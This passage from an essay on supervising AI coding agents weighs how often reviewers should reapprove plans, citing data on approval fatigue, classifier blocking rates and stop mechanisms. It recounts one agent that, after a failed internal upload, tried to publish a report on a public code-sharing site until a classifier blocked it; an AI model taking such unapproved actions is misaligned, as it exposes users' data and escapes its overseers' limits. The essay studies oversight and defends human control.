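In a more worrying test, 1,053 paid testers were each shown one clearly dangerous command among the requests in a session, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in the session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its decision differed from the tester's in 806 cases. The testers weren't working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful, and Anthropic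 has a commercial interest in showing that its classifier can replace manual approval.

The plan rejections are harder to interpret because Anthropic doesn't separate those that discard all the work so far from those that discard little or none. A rejection before work starts wastes almost nothing, and a user who rejects a plan may want only one step changed. If 39% of reviews did discard all the work so far, the toy task would take 9.7 intervals with one review per interval and 40 with two.

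People also change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent work longer without approving each step, but interrupt it more often. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the same Anthropic study, reports that interruptions rose from 5% to around 9% of turns. These users seem to have moved from approving everything in advance to watching and stepping in. Manual approval of each action was the default at the time, but Anthropic made the classifier the default on most of its plans in August 2026, so current habits may differ.

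Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for the loss of attention that comes with too many approval requests. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, describe the same problem at Cursor, another maker of programming tools. Some users switch the requests off altogether, and by June 2026 a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started that way.

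### The case for frequent review

Frequent review catches errors early. If the agent starts misreading dates on Monday afternoon, a manager who checks its work on Tuesday can save most of the week's work. Frequent review also limits how much one approval allows. If an agent can spend \$200 a day, it can waste at most \$200 under a daily approval but \$1,400 under a weekly one. If long runs do make agents less predictable, these benefits matter most on long tasks.

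Review also protects against a bad first plan. Suppose one of the two plans in the toy model is a dead end. An agent that always keeps its first plan then fails half the time. An agent that picks a plan at random before every interval eventually succeeds, but it takes 30 intervals on average because it must follow the right plan for four intervals in a row. If the agent keeps its plan and a reviewer checks progress after two intervals, the reviewer can catch the dead end. The agent then finishes in four intervals if the first plan was good and six if it wasn't, for an average of five.

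Most of these benefits come from being able to inspect the work and stop it, and none requires a new plan at every review.

More reviews help only while reviewers pay attention. If a fresh reviewer catches 17% of dangerous commands and a tired one catches 5%, three independent reviews by tired reviewers catch 14%, fewer than a single review by a fresh reviewer. Prompts can also interfere with the work, as they may have for the vehicle operators who initially received one every 30 seconds.

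### A procedure for reapproval

The agent should keep the approved plan at each review unless it can name something that has changed. It starts each review from a saved copy that shows which steps it has finished, what the remaining steps depend on, why the reviewer chose this plan and when the work is due. The review doesn't move the due date. If the work is due on Friday, a review on Tuesday leaves four days, not five, and an agent that needs until Saturday has to request the extra day.

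Permission to continue should be separate from permission to change the plan. On Tuesday the manager first decides whether the agent may go on working under the approved plan. A second decision is needed only if either of them proposes a change, and refusing the change doesn't stop the work. If the manager is away and the permission runs out, the agent should save its work and pause without writing another plan.

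A new reviewer needs to know the previous reviewer's reasons. Otherwise, the new reviewer may reverse a carefully made choice, and the previous reviewer may later change it back. A sensible rule is that a new reviewer can stop the work at any time but needs new information, or a gain larger than a set margin, to replace a sound plan. Tewari penalizes each changed action partly because overseers may already have approved the old plan.

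The page that reviewers see should show how the new plan differs from the old one and how much work the change would waste. Suppose the agent proposes to move the remaining records by year of purchase. This would take 20 hours, plus 5 hours to redo Monday's work, while the old plan has 22 hours left. The change would therefore add 3 hours, but a manager who saw only the new plan couldn't know this. The page should also list anything the agent has done that wasn't in the approved plan.

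Reviews should follow events as well as a clock. Useful events include:

- the next step is one that the agent can't undo, such as deleting the old database
- a fact that the plan depends on has changed
- the agent has departed from the approved plan
- spending has passed a limit, or progress has stopped

Claude Code goes back to asking a person for approval if its classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session. Anthropic describes a case in which an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent then tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked this, and the user was asked what to do. A daily review would have come too late, because the agent made this dangerous change of plan within minutes.

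Scheduled reviews are still necessary for events that no trigger covers. The database agent could have one review a day, timed to fall after it finishes one country and before it starts the next. If a review falls in the middle of a country, the manager can still stop the agent, but any optional change waits until that country is finished.

No published test compares this whole procedure with ordinary reapproval. A firm could run one by giving the same tasks to two groups of agents and reviewing both equally often. One group would write a new plan at each review, and the other would carry its plan forward. The firm would compare completion times, abandoned work and how many deliberately planted errors the reviewers caught. The errors are needed because a procedure that only made reviewers passive could otherwise look like a success.

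### Stop requests

An agent's commitment to its plan must not delay a stop or a correction. Margins, waiting times and penalties for lost work apply only when the agent or a reviewer wants to replace one acceptable plan with another. If an authorised person tells the agent to stop, it should stop at once, even if it is one step from finishing.

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its AI models in September 2026. *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reports that the code would require the models never to resist correction or shutdown, and to treat any breach of the code as a failure even if they finish the task. Microsoft invited comments for six weeks and planned to train its models on the code afterwards. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page document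 that will guide the company's models in 2027 and beyond.

A written rule doesn't guarantee that a trained model will follow it, so the stop should also work without the model's cooperation, for example by cutting off its access to the database. One authorised person should be able to trigger it, and it should take effect before any discussion of how much work it wastes. Restarting should need the normal approval. Corrections should work the same way. If a manager sees that the agent is copying card numbers into the wrong table, the agent has to stop at once and can report afterwards how much work the interruption wasted.

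Saving an agent's finished work makes it easier to stop the agent on mere suspicion. Suppose half of all reviews in the toy model end in a needless stop, but each stop only pauses the agent until the next review, without losing finished work. The task then takes 8 intervals on average, whether reviews come once or twice per interval. When the same share of reviews changed the plan and wiped out the work, the task took an average of 15 intervals with one review per interval and 127.5 with two.

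Some steps are dangerous to interrupt, such as a transfer that would be left with half-written records. The agent should address this before the first approval by dividing the transfer into small batches that it can cancel cleanly. The reviewer should send back any plan that contains a six-hour step no one can safely interrupt.
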